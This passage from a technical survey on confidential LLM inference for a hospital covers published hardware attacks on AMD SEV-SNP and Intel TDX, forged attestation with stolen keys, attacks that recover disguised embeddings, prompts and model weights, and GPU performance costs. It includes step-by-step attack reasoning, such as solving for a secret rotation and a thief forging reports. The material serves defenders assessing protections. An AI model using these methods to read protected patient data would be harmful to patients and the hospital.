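| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Read and altered memory, forged the stored measurement | Accepted as in scope; fixed firmware available |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Read and altered memory, forged reports | Secure Processor firmware in August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
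| SKYFALL (CVE-2026-40671) | Hypervisor | EPYC | Read registers and a disk key | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | EPYC with multithreading on | Altered a guest's execution, recovered a private key | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Root secret extraction | Hypervisor and firmware | Zen 3 | Forged reports for any firmware version | No action |

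The server maker Thomas-Krenn lists a flaw that matches the Staleus attack, along with its fix, in *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The list describes the result as lost updates and possible data corruption. A customer who read only that might not realise that the researchers had gained full access to a CVM's memory.

### Circuit boards on the memory bus

An attacker who can open the server has cheaper and longer-lasting options. Three teams have built interposers or probes for the connection between the processor and its memory modules.

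Battering RAM uses a board that costs about $50 and works on DDR4, an older type of memory. The board can make two addresses lead to the same place in memory. AMD processors check for this at startup, but the board behaves normally until the check is over. On Intel's SGX, which encrypts all protected programs on a server with the same key, the attacker could read and write plaintext. SEV-SNP gives each guest its own key, so on AMD the attacker could only copy ciphertext and put it back later. This still let the attacker defeat attestation by restoring a trusted measurement after loading different software.

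TEE.fail monitors traffic to and from DDR5 memory, the type in current servers, using second-hand laboratory equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack doesn't alter the data, but it reveals when the same ciphertext returns to the same address. According to Shen and Qin's summary, it extracted the key that Intel uses to certify a TDX machine's attestation. On AMD it bypassed ciphertext hiding, which doesn't protect against a probe on the memory wires.

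In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google announced DDRop, a hardware attack that costs less than $200. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the attack uses a board to make a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old value stays in place and decrypts correctly. The researchers say this is the first attack to alter DDR5 memory traffic, since earlier DDR5 devices could only observe it.

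On Intel TDX, researchers used a dropped write to corrupt the tables that determine which memory belongs to which virtual machine. Their own virtual machine could then read a victim's memory and switch the victim into debug mode. Afterwards they restored the original data, so the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also overwrote a launch measurement, which let a virtual machine they controlled pass as a trusted one.

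DDRop also works on SEV-SNP. With the board in place, a guest can read an old value without getting the error that AMD's design is meant to produce. A doctor the hospital had just removed from its list of authorised users might therefore keep her access.

| Device | Cost | Memory | Effect on Intel | Effect on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Plaintext access to SGX programs | Old ciphertext restored, attestation defeated |
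| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation key stolen | Ciphertext hiding bypassed |
| DDRop | Under $200 | DDR5 | TDX memory read, debugging turned on, measurement replaced | Old data accepted as current |

### One stolen key, many machines

Most of these attacks expose only the server the attacker controls, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can deceive a hospital whose server nobody has tampered with.

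Suppose a thief buys a used Milan server, extracts its root secret at home and derives a key for the latest firmware version. The thief then uses an ordinary computer to write a report containing the hospital's approved measurement, a policy with debugging off, and a hash of the key broker's random number and the thief's public key. The thief signs the report with the derived key and sends it to the broker with AMD's certificate for that chip.

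The broker finds a valid signature, a genuine certificate and every value it expected, so it encrypts the record key with the thief's public key and sends it, although no CVM exists. Inspecting the report more closely would not reveal the forgery, because a real report contains the same kind of data signed with the same kind of key.

The thief does have to answer in the CVM's place when the hospital tries to connect to it. An outsider would have to divert the hospital's traffic or break into the provider's network to do this, but a dishonest cloud operator already controls that network and also holds the encrypted letters.

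TEE.fail extended this to GPUs without a stolen NVIDIA key. An operator with Intel's key could forge a report for a CVM that didn't exist and present it with a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else. The operator could then send the prompts to a GPU with its protections off and read them there.

### When the feared party owns the building

AMD says the physical attacks fall outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. Its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits the Battering RAM researchers among others, announces no plans for a fix. AMD gives the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). DDRop falls under the same exclusion, and Intel does not promise protection against physical replay either.

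The answer is reasonable for a hospital that fears a remote intruder, because someone in another country with a stolen administrator password can't attach a board to a memory module.

It is much less satisfactory if the hospital fears the cloud company. DDRop requires control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine, and the company has both. AMD's 2020 view that such attacks need significant resources is also hard to maintain now that a board for them costs less than $200 and its designs and attack code are published, although using the board still takes skill.

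The exclusion also assumes that the attacker must reach the hospital's own server. But an attacker with a stolen key can do the physical work on any server of the right kind, so guards and cameras at the provider's data centre don't help.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access. AMD also places this attack outside its threat model, but released fixes for it anyway. AMD may have treated this attack differently because a firmware update can correct a flaw in the Secure Processor but can't add a missing check to memory hardware.

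Even so, the hardware makes spying harder for a dishonest company. Once the known software flaws are fixed, someone has to modify a server and keep quiet about it, whereas without the hardware one administrator can copy the hospital's prompts from a console. Most large providers would have a lot to lose if an employee talked. That is little reassurance to a hospital worried about a government ordering its provider to cooperate, because the provider might have no choice.

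### What the hospital can demand

Requiring a minimum firmware version is the easiest defence against the software attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on Fabricked, lists the lowest SEV-SNP firmware version that a verifier should accept: 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. If the broker enforces these minimums, a host with older firmware can't get the records.

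Requiring a safe version protects only against flaws that AMD has fixed and announced. The ETH Zurich group reported Fabricked in August 2025, AMD released the first fix in November, and the public bulletin followed in April 2026. Before November there was no safe version, and from then until April the hospital had no public reason to require one. On Milan, a thief with the root secret can falsely claim whatever version the broker requires.

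The usual remedy for a stolen key is for AMD to revoke the chip's certificate, after which a verifier that checks for revocations will reject reports signed with that key. But AMD first has to learn which chip's key was stolen. It could instead revoke all Milan certificates, which would cut off every honest customer who still uses those processors. The hospital can exclude Milan processors on its own by having its broker reject every certificate signed with Milan's intermediate key.

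A list of approved chips would further limit the attack. AMD's usual attestation key identifies the individual processor, so the provider could tell the hospital which processors are in its data centre and the broker could refuse all others, including the thief's used server. For this to work, the hospital would have to refuse AMD's substitute key, which hides the chip's identity. The list would give little protection against the provider, which could extract keys from the approved chips. An independent inspector who recorded the chips and sealed the servers would help more.

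Proving the CVM's location is harder. The hospital could time the CVM's replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the request must come from less than 100 kilometres away. This would rule out a distant thief, but an ordinary server in the same building as the real one could reply just as quickly.

Apple's rule that attestation must rely on at least two manufacturers deals with stolen keys more directly, provided that each manufacturer's evidence is tied to the same machine. The hospital has reports from AMD and NVIDIA, but an attacker who can forge the processor's report can pair it with a genuine report from a GPU in another machine, as TEE.fail showed with Intel.

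Only better memory protection would address interposers directly. Integrity protection stores an authentication tag with each block of memory, so the processor can detect if someone has changed or moved it. Intel offers this as an optional mode on newer Xeon processors and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. The DDRop team read a victim's memory and turned on debugging only in TDX's default mode, so the hospital should ask for the integrity mode.

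A tag alone can't show that a block is current, because an old block still matches its old tag. Checking freshness requires a record of the latest version where the attacker can't reach it. A hash tree with its root inside the processor would work, but it adds a lot of work on a large server. A terabyte of memory holds about 17 billion 64-byte blocks. If each hash covers eight items below it, the tree has 12 levels, and a read could require a check at each level. Caching the upper levels would reduce the work, but current server designs omit the freshness check.

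AMD's EPYC 9006 series may resist physical attacks better, since AMD lists mitigations for them. AMD says servers with these sixth-generation processors are shipping and that cloud machines from Microsoft and Oracle will follow. Before relying on them, the hospital should find out whether the mitigations include a freshness check, and wait for outside researchers to test the processors with a board like DDRop's.

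### If the signatures themselves fail

All of these defences assume that nobody can forge a signature without stealing a key. AMD's attestation keys use ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, and its firmware signatures use RSA. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both. An attacker with one could calculate a private key from a public certificate, without access to the server.

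The hospital can move its own network connections to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, but it can't change how a processor signs its attestation reports. It should ask AMD and NVIDIA when they will support post-quantum signatures for attestation, and whether the processors and GPUs it is about to rent could be updated or would need replacing.

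## Whether the server can undo the disguise

Disguised embeddings are useful only if the server can still tell which letters resemble a question, and a disguised model must still give the right answers. The designer therefore has to leave some structure in the data, and an operator can study that structure to work out the secret.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because the server can't read the similarity scores it calculates. A server that searches disguised embeddings can.

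### Solving for a rotation

Suppose the hospital multiplies every embedding by a secret rotation *Q*, and its database includes two public leaflets. The operator computes the leaflets' embeddings with the same embedding model and gets (1, 2) and (3, 1). If the operator can tell which stored vectors belong to the leaflets, perhaps from their upload times, it also knows the disguised versions, (2.2, 0.4) and (2.6, −1.8).

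Put the originals in the rows of a matrix *E* and the disguised versions in the rows of *V*. Then *EQ* = *V*, so

*Q* = *E*⁻¹*V*

The inverse of *E* has the rows (−0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.2), which gives

first row of *Q*: −0.2 × (2.2, 0.4) + 0.4 × (2.6, −1.8) = (0.6, −0.8)

second row of *Q*: 0.6 × (2.2, 0.4) − 0.2 × (2.6, −1.8) = (0.8, 0.6)

The operator now has the whole secret, so it can turn any other disguised vector, such as (1.4, −0.2), back into the original, here (1, 1), and then use a method like Vec2Text to recover the text.

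If each embedding has *d* numbers, the operator needs *d* pairs in which no embedding is a weighted sum of the others. An ordinary computer can invert a matrix of 1,536 rows in about a second. If the hospital has added noise, the operator collects more pairs and looks for the *Q* that minimizes ‖*EQ* − *V*‖².

Some disguises leak information even without any pairs. The scheme in ppRAG only scales embeddings and adds a little noise. With its designers' settings, an embedding of length 1 grows to about 3, and the noise is shorter than 0.225, so the direction changes by less than 5 degrees. An operator with the embedding model could embed a guess, such as "warfarin stopped after a bleed", and look for stored vectors that point in a similar direction. This could show which letters are about bleeding, though it wouldn't recover their exact wording.

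### Counting words in a secret vocabulary

AloePri's fixed secret vocabulary makes the hospital's prompts a substitution cipher, and people have broken such ciphers for centuries by counting.

In an invented example, "patient" appears 9,000 times in a million words of ordinary clinic notes, "pain" 4,000 times and "warfarin" 150 times. The server counts "cloud" 9,100 times, "spoon" 3,950 times and "bicycle" 148 times in a million words of the hospital's disguised prompts. "Cloud" probably stands for "patient" and "spoon" for "pain". "Bicycle" is harder to identify because many words appear about 150 times in the clinic notes, so the count gives only a shortlist. The words around "bicycle" can narrow that list.

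In tests by Lin and colleagues, this attack worked best when the attacker had other questions from the same collection. Even then, the right word was among the attacker's ten best guesses only 3.19% of the time. With a different collection of medical conversations, the rate was 0.43%.

A retrieval system would give the attacker more disguised text to analyse, because every prompt contains several retrieved letters as well as a question. Most prompts also begin with the same instructions. If the hospital copied those instructions from a published template, the operator could line up the two versions and read off the code for every word in them. A single known referral letter would also reveal the code for each word it contains, and those codes would work on every other prompt until the hospital prepared a new model. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker can see disguised prompts and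 answers but isn't given the matching originals.

The server can also attack the altered weights with the vocabulary-matching attack, which sorts the numbers in each row before comparing it with the public model. The attack recovered more than 30% of tokens from Qwen2.5-14B when the embedding table had half the recommended noise, and 13.51% at the recommended setting.

Sorting discards useful information about which column each number came from. An attacker who first worked out the column order, perhaps from the column totals, could compare rows number by number, and random noise hides much less in a comparison of thousands of numbers. This attack is only a possibility, but it is a good reason not to treat the published recovery rates as upper limits. Those rates come from tests that Lin and colleagues ran on their own design, and an outsider would have more incentive to find a better attack.

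### Shuffled internal states

Some designs speed up cryptographic inference by letting one party see the model's internal states in shuffled order. *PermLLM* (2024) defends this on the grounds that there are more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders, but acknowledges that it has no information-theoretic proof of security.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can recover the text without trying the possible orders. The attack is easiest to follow on unshuffled states. Most language models read from left to right, so the internal state at the first token depends on that token alone. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model and keeps the one whose state matches. The attacker then tries every possible second token after that first one, and so on.

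Guessing a 50-token prompt one token at a time, with a vocabulary of 128,000, takes at most 6.4 million trials. Trying every possible prompt would take more than 10^255. Thomas and colleagues also used a language model to try the most likely tokens first, which reduced the search to about 100 tokens per position and about two minutes per prompt. The hidden states never match perfectly, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the attack accepts a close match.

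They tested it on 1,000 passages of web text, each cut to 50 tokens, and on six layers of two open models. It recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma 2 2B and between 99.7% and 100% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer. A smaller test with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

Shuffling doesn't help much because it moves the numbers without changing them. If a state is (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) and the server sees (0.7, 0.3, −1.2), the attacker can sort both lists and find that they match. Thomas and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery against three kinds of shuffling and conclude that three published schemes, including PermLLM, are insecure. *Hidden No More*, the conference version of this work, reports that the attack is also effective against several defences that add noise.

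PermLLM anticipated this kind of search but predicted that it would need exponential computing power. It also pointed out that its protocol shows the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt. This second argument holds if the hospital's own computers take the user's role, but not if the hospital pays another company to do so.

The attack normally requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model. It doesn't work directly on ConjFormer or AloePri, because sorting can't undo a secret rotation or key matrix. But a rotation preserves the states' lengths and the angles between them, so an attacker with the exact weights could compare those instead. ConjFormer therefore depends heavily on the client keeping its fine-tuned embedding table private.

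In *Cascade* (2025), Thomas and colleagues propose a defence that divides a prompt's tokens among several parties, so that none sees the states for the whole prompt. They say it is orders of magnitude faster than existing schemes and that their analysis and tests show it resists both their own attack and earlier ones. As with multiparty computation, the hospital would have to find several companies that won't pool what they see.

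### Deeper layers and missing weights

A designer might hope to protect the prompt by showing the server only the later layers, after the model has processed the words many times. Dong and colleagues tested this on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. Their attack adjusts a set of made-up input vectors until the model produces the internal states that the server saw, then picks the tokens closest to those vectors. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, using the better variant of the attack where they tried both:

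| Layer the attacker saw | Prompts recovered exactly | Token matching (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.61% | 88.22 |
| 16 | 31.73% | 69.13 |
| 24 | 27.35% | 75.32 |
| 32 | 3.97% | 55.97 |

Exact recovery was less common at deeper layers, but the token-matching score fell by less than half by the last layer. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that early layers leak more than late ones. Two of its attacks reconstructed over 90% of prompts' content, and the third, under tighter constraints, usually reconstructed more than 50%.

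Keeping a model's weights secret gives some protection. Dong and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on medical text. They imitated it using only the public Llama 3 and a training set. Their best token-matching score on mental health messages was about 43, compared with more than 90 when they had the target's weights.

Another of their attacks needs no weights. The attacker sends its own texts through the target model, records the internal states, and trains a second model to translate those states back into text. Against Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered 61.38% of short prompts exactly. Against a 70-billion-weight Llama model, it scored 90.75 on long mental health messages but only 60.44 on programming questions, which were less like the attacker's training texts. A hospital's notes might be unusual enough to make the attack harder, but an operator with some similar notes could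 train on those.

Dong and colleagues attacked undisguised states, so their results don't show that AloePri fails. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the complete AloePri design reduced this kind of recovery to zero.

### Four kinds of security, two attackers

Suppose cardiology and psychiatry share one vector database, and each department uses its own secret transformation to disguise both its letters and its questions. A cardiologist's question then ends up near cardiology letters and far from psychiatric ones. This appears to give the hospital access control as well as a disguise.

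In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published methods of this kind and a combination of two of them. One of the three was distance-comparison-preserving encryption, in a public implementation by the company IronCore. The tests used a collection of medical questions and answers and three embedding models, with 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per embedding.

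Of the two attackers, the curious provider sees only the disguised vectors in the database. The curious user has an account in one department and, with the provider's help, obtains pairs of original and disguised embeddings from another department. In one test, this user can also send the database a vector they made themselves.

| Property | Who tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: a search returns only the right department's letters | Ordinary users | Held in every test |
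| Confidentiality: nobody can recover the original embeddings | The curious user, with pairs | Failed after 200 to 400 pairs |
| Forgery resistance: nobody can make a valid question for another department | The curious user, with pairs and direct access to the search | Failed after 200 to 1,800 pairs |
| Membership hiding: nobody can tell which department a vector belongs to | The curious provider, with no pairs | Failed almost completely |

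Without isolation, every search returned at least one unauthorised document, and about 86% of the returned chunks were unauthorised. With any of the isolation methods, no search returned anything unauthorised.

For methods that add a marker to each vector, Nouyep and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees isolation. Suppose every original embedding has length 1, and each department adds its own marker of length *M*, at right angles to the other departments' markers. Before rescaling, two vectors from the same department have a similarity of at least *M*² − 1, and two from different departments have at most 1. The right department therefore always ranks first if *M*² > 2. The proof doesn't account for noise or address whether anyone can undo the disguise.

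Recovering 1,024-dimensional embeddings exactly takes 1,024 pairs, but the attackers needed far fewer. One reason is that Nouyep and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a search with the recovered vectors returned at least eight of the same top ten results. Another is that real embeddings vary mostly in a limited number of directions. In the largest model, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. The same procedure needed about 300 pairs on undisguised vectors, so the disguise barely increased the number of pairs required.

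Forging a question was harder when each department had a fully secret transformation. The attacker needed 500 pairs with the smallest embedding model and as many as 1,800 with the largest. In a method that used the same rotation for every department and changed only the marker, an attacker could learn the rotation from their own department's pairs and then find the target department's marker with just one of its pairs.

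The membership result is the most worrying for a hospital whose users are honest, because the provider achieved it without help. Embeddings tend to gather around a common average, and each secret transformation shifts that average differently. A standard clustering program could therefore sort the vectors by department. Its groupings matched the true departments with a score between 0.97 and 1.00, where random sorting scores about 0. If the operator could also link a vector to Anna Weber, it would learn that she had a psychiatric record without reading the record itself.

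The other two failures require a lot of help. Nouyep and colleagues describe their curious user as a test of how much protection remains after pairs leak. They don't assume that pairs always leak. They tested research software on a single sample and increased the number of pairs in steps of 100 or more, so the counts are approximate.

### Stealing disguised weights

Some split designs are meant to keep the model secret. A company fine-tunes a public model on private data and installs it on a customer's device. A small TEE handles the steps that need little computation, while an ordinary GPU multiplies by disguised weights. The hospital would be in the company's position if it had trained a model on its own notes and wanted to run it on someone else's GPUs.

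Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published disguises are special cases of one formula:

*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

*S* changes a small fraction of the weights, *L* adds a mask with a simple repeating structure, *D* rescales each column, and Π shuffles the columns. Designers chose these operations because a small TEE can reverse them with little computation.

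The disguise does little to hide a column's direction. Suppose a secret column is (3, 4), and the disguise doubles it to (6, 8) and moves it to a different position. The matching column in the public model might be (2.9, 4.1), because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The disguised and public columns still point in nearly the same direction, so the attacker can match them and undo the shuffle.

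The mask *L* is harder to remove, but changing the keys helps the attacker because each change produces a new disguise of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues' Collapse attack lines up the columns of four such versions and identifies the mask as the part that differs between them. The attacker then subtracts the mask, matches the columns to the public model, and fine-tunes the result on no more than 1% of the original training data.

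Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models, the largest with 1.54 billion weights, in ten combinations of model and classification task. The stolen models were correct about 90% of the time on average, compared with 91.11% for an attacker who had the real weights and 62.51% for one who fine-tuned the public model without using the disguised weights. An attacker who started directly from the disguised weights got only about 40%, so a designer who tested only that attack might have concluded that the disguise was very effective.

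Zhou and colleagues also propose a repair that mixes rows together as well as columns. It reduced Collapse's average accuracy to 62.23%, about the same as ignoring the disguised weights. But in one test of a small Qwen model, the attack still scored 66.94%, compared with 51.17% without the disguised weights. They claim no general security for the repair because they tested it only against the original Collapse, not a version adapted to the repair.

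Collapse steals model weights and doesn't recover inputs such as a doctor's question. It also doesn't break Talaria or GELO, which disguise inputs and expose the weights to the ordinary GPU. But it is a warning to their designers, because they also need a disguise simple enough to keep the TEE's computation low.

### What the defenders can answer

The obvious remedy is to add noise, but it has to hide the data from the attacker while leaving them usable by the model. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) studies this trade-off for prompts that the client randomises. In practice, the range of settings that achieve both can be narrow. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including random changes to the input and differential privacy. None stopped the version of their attack that works without the model's weights, unless it also made the model much less useful.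 In Nouyep and colleagues' tests, noise limited how accurately the attacker could reproduce the search results but barely changed the number of pairs needed for the attack.

Changing the key more often can help or hurt, depending on what stays the same. A new vocabulary for AloePri forces the server to restart its word counts. A new rotation for the vector database makes old pairs useless for finding the new rotation, and Nouyep and colleagues suggest this as a remedy, though they haven't tested it. But the underlying letters stay the same, so if the hospital adds fresh noise each time, an operator who kept the old copies could line them up and average out the noise. Averaging four copies would halve it. Collapse succeeds for much the same reason.

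Lin and colleagues' strongest argument is that they transform the weights together with the data. The model can then compensate for a disguise that would otherwise ruin its answers, and the server never sees ordinary internal states. This explains why AloePri did so much better than methods that change only words or embeddings. However, the transformations must cancel somewhere for the answer to be right, and the server holds all of the altered weights. It can multiply them in any combination to look for a place where the transformations cancel.

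The last defence is to deny the attacker any pairs. The hospital could keep public leaflets in a separate index, write its own prompt instructions and check who can add documents. It could also have a trusted server approve each search, as Nouyep and colleagues suggest, so that a forged question never reaches the database. These precautions are sensible, but a hospital receives letters from outside every day and can't easily hide their contents from the people who wrote them. Nouyep and colleagues also point to methods that align two sets of embeddings without any pairs, so denying the attacker pairs doesn't guarantee protection.

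### Proofs, tests and silent failures

The guarantees have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Rotating all embeddings leaves search results unchanged | Proved |
| A large enough marker keeps departments' search results apart | Proved, without noise |
| AloePri's altered weights improve on randomising the words alone | Proved, but the improvement is negligible at the recommended settings |
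| AloePri hides most of a prompt | Its designers' own attacks recovered few tokens |
| Cascade hides a prompt from each separate party | Its designers' analysis and tests against known attacks |
| Zhou and colleagues' repair protects weights | One attack, not adapted to the repair |
| Shuffling internal states hides a prompt | Broken for open models |
| Secret transformations hide embeddings from someone with a few hundred pairs | Broken for the methods Nouyep and colleagues tested |

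The solid proofs show that the disguised system still works. The evidence that it keeps data secret comes mostly from failed attacks, which carry more weight when outsiders have tried hard for years. AloePri is too new to have been tested that way, so a hospital should probably not rely on it alone to protect patient records.

Hardware has failed too, and an operator could exploit a flaw without the hospital noticing. But once the flaw is published, the hospital can respond. After Fabricked, AMD released new firmware and listed the lowest safe version, so a key broker could refuse machines running anything older. A disguise has no attestation, and often no company is responsible for fixing it. An operator who found a way to undo it could keep returning correct answers, and the hospital would have nothing to check.

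An operator can store disguised prompts for years at little cost and read all of them once someone publishes a good attack on the disguise. If the hospital replaced AloePri the same afternoon, the doctor's next question would be safe, but the operator could still read the earlier one about Anna Weber. A flaw in SEV-SNP wouldn't normally reveal questions that a confidential virtual machine had already answered, because the keys that protected them in memory and on the network would be gone. It could expose stored letters, though, if it let a thief trick the broker into releasing the letters' key.

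## What each approach costs to run and deploy

Confidential mode can reduce a GPU's throughput (the number of tokens it produces per second) by almost nothing or by more than half, depending heavily on the software and the load. The losses come from traffic between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine (CVM). The arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed.

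### A benchmark with a five-minute queue

In July 2026, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared the two modes on a machine rented from Google. They sent requests to two openly published models at a fixed rate:

| | Mistral-7B, normal | Mistral-7B, confidential | Qwen3-30B-A3B, normal | Qwen3-30B-A3B, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
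| Requests sent per second | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average wait for the first token | 280 s | 341 s | 395 s | 504 s |
| Average time for the whole answer | 315 s | 381 s | 415 s | 527 s |
| Tokens per second, all requests | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |

Confidential mode raised latency by about 21% for Mistral and 27 to 30% for Qwen. It cut throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to normal mode, the baseline used in most other tests. Wang and colleagues report drops of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference by the confidential-mode figure.

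No doctor would wait five minutes for an answer, but the waits were that long because requests arrived much faster than the GPU could handle them. In a second test, one H100 completed at most 1.54 Mistral requests a second, so a queue built up when they arrived at ten a second, and nearly 90% of the average response time passed before the first token. The rest of the answer took about 40 seconds instead of 35 with Mistral and 23 instead of 20 with Qwen, an increase of about 15% in both cases. That is probably closer to the slowdown a doctor would notice on a system with spare capacity.

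### Why other tests give different figures

NVIDIA says confidential mode on its Blackwell GPUs reaches up to 98% of normal performance. In its tests of a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on a B300 server with Intel TDX, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with a median loss of 3.5% across 14 results, so "up to 98%" describes the better cases. NVIDIA also measured the wait for the first token but left it out of its results table.

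Part of the difference is a fixed delay. Each time the software tells the GPU to start a piece of work, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds, as Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200. The serving program vLLM needed about 185 such instructions for each step of a small model, where a step produces one token for every prompt in the batch. That added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. If a step normally takes *t* and confidential mode adds *c*, the share of throughput lost is

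loss = *c* / (*t* + *c*)

which here is 2.28 / 6.79, or about 34%. If a larger model took 20 milliseconds per step, the same delay would cost only 10%. Recording the whole sequence of instructions in advance and sending it as one, a technique called a CUDA graph, removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The formula helps explain an often-quoted result from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which reported overhead below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. That model produced only about 2.5 tokens a second in their setup, or one every 400 milliseconds, so a few milliseconds of delay would have made little difference. By contrast, *EnclaveX* reports losses of 35.0 to 62.8% for a small, heavily optimised model on an H200, with the largest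 loss when the model handled one prompt at a time.

Copying the new tokens back to the CVM causes another delay. Serving programs normally prepare the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode they have to wait for it. Asad and Grunseid lost 34 to 39% of throughput this way with the standard version of SGLang, another serving program. With the copy moved to a separate worker and some other fixes, they usually lost under 1%, though on a much larger model, which would have lost less anyway. But they also report that the fixes cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as in normal mode. NVIDIA used similar fixes in its test.

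Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost throughput in vLLM with one setting that stops it from trying to overlap the two tasks. They ran most tests only once, so small differences in their results mean little.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Load | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | More requests than the GPU could handle | Not stated | 15.0% and 17.5% |
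| NVIDIA | B300, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4 to 256 requests at once | SGLang with fixes | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 at once | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 at once | SGLang with fixes | Under 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | Several, up to 120 billion weights | From light use to 128 at once | vLLM | 1.1–27.6% |
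| *EnclaveX* | H200, Intel TDX | Llama 3.1 8B | Batches of 1 to 64 | TensorRT-LLM | 35.0–62.8% |

The H100 benchmark and NVIDIA's Blackwell result used different GPUs, models, loads and probably software, so the gap between them doesn't show that Blackwell is better at confidential computing. A faster GPU can lose a larger share of its performance, because the computing time *t* shrinks while the overhead *c* doesn't. With the same model and software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on a B300.

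### What retrieval adds

With retrieved letters in the prompt, the model reads a lot of text to write an answer of perhaps two sentences. This can reduce throughput when the model runs on several GPUs. A common way to share a model is tensor parallelism, which splits every layer among the GPUs, so they must combine their results at each layer over encrypted connections. Using tensor parallelism and 256-token answers, Asad and Grunseid lost 9.0% of throughput with 4,000-token prompts and 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. With a different model, which they divided among the GPUs without splitting the attention layers, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts got longer. They had turned off some optimisations for both tests, so the trends matter more than the exact figures.

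Confidential mode loses more performance when models are moved in and out of the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 switching between three models. Normal mode handled 45 to 70% more requests than confidential mode, equivalent to a 31 to 41% loss in confidential mode. The hospital should therefore keep its language model loaded rather than swap it with the embedding model and reranker. Loading a model after a restart can also be slow, but Yin and Wang cut the time for a model with 120 billion weights from 287 seconds to 8.4 by sending the data over several secure channels at once.

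In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured how much Intel TDX slows retrieval. They ran the search program Elasticsearch inside a TDX machine, using keyword search, keyword search with a reranker, and search by embeddings. All three were 6 to 7% slower than without protection.

They also ran Llama 2 without a GPU. TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% on one processor and by 12 to 24% on two, compared with an unprotected server. At Google's prices, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected processor for single short prompts. The processor was no longer cheaper when they processed 128 prompts together or made the prompts longer. The hospital's prompts each contain several letters, so it would probably want the GPU.

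### The evidence for AMD SEV-SNP

Most of these results come from Intel TDX, but Chrapek and colleagues ran their GPU test on an H100 rented from Azure, whose confidential GPU machines use SEV-SNP, as Microsoft confirms. Llama 2 7B lost 4.4 to 7.5% of its throughput, with smaller losses for longer prompts and larger batches. They couldn't switch confidential mode on and off on one server, so they compared two types of rented machine, and hidden differences between the machines may have affected the result. Still, the test gives no reason to think SEV-SNP is much slower than TDX for a language model.

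SEV-SNP's overhead is less predictable for databases. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports less than 3% overhead for a small in-memory database. But in *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), one query took 2.25 times as many processor cycles under SEV-SNP, although it executed only 1.23 times as many instructions. The researchers attribute this to the extra checks on memory access. Searching a vector index also involves reading from scattered memory locations, so the hospital should time its own searches before choosing a machine.

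### A service with 100 requests a second

Suppose a company wants to answer 100 requests a second for many hospitals. If one GPU completes *r* requests a second, the company needs 100 / *r* GPUs, rounded up. In the second test by Wang and colleagues, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the highest rates gave these results:

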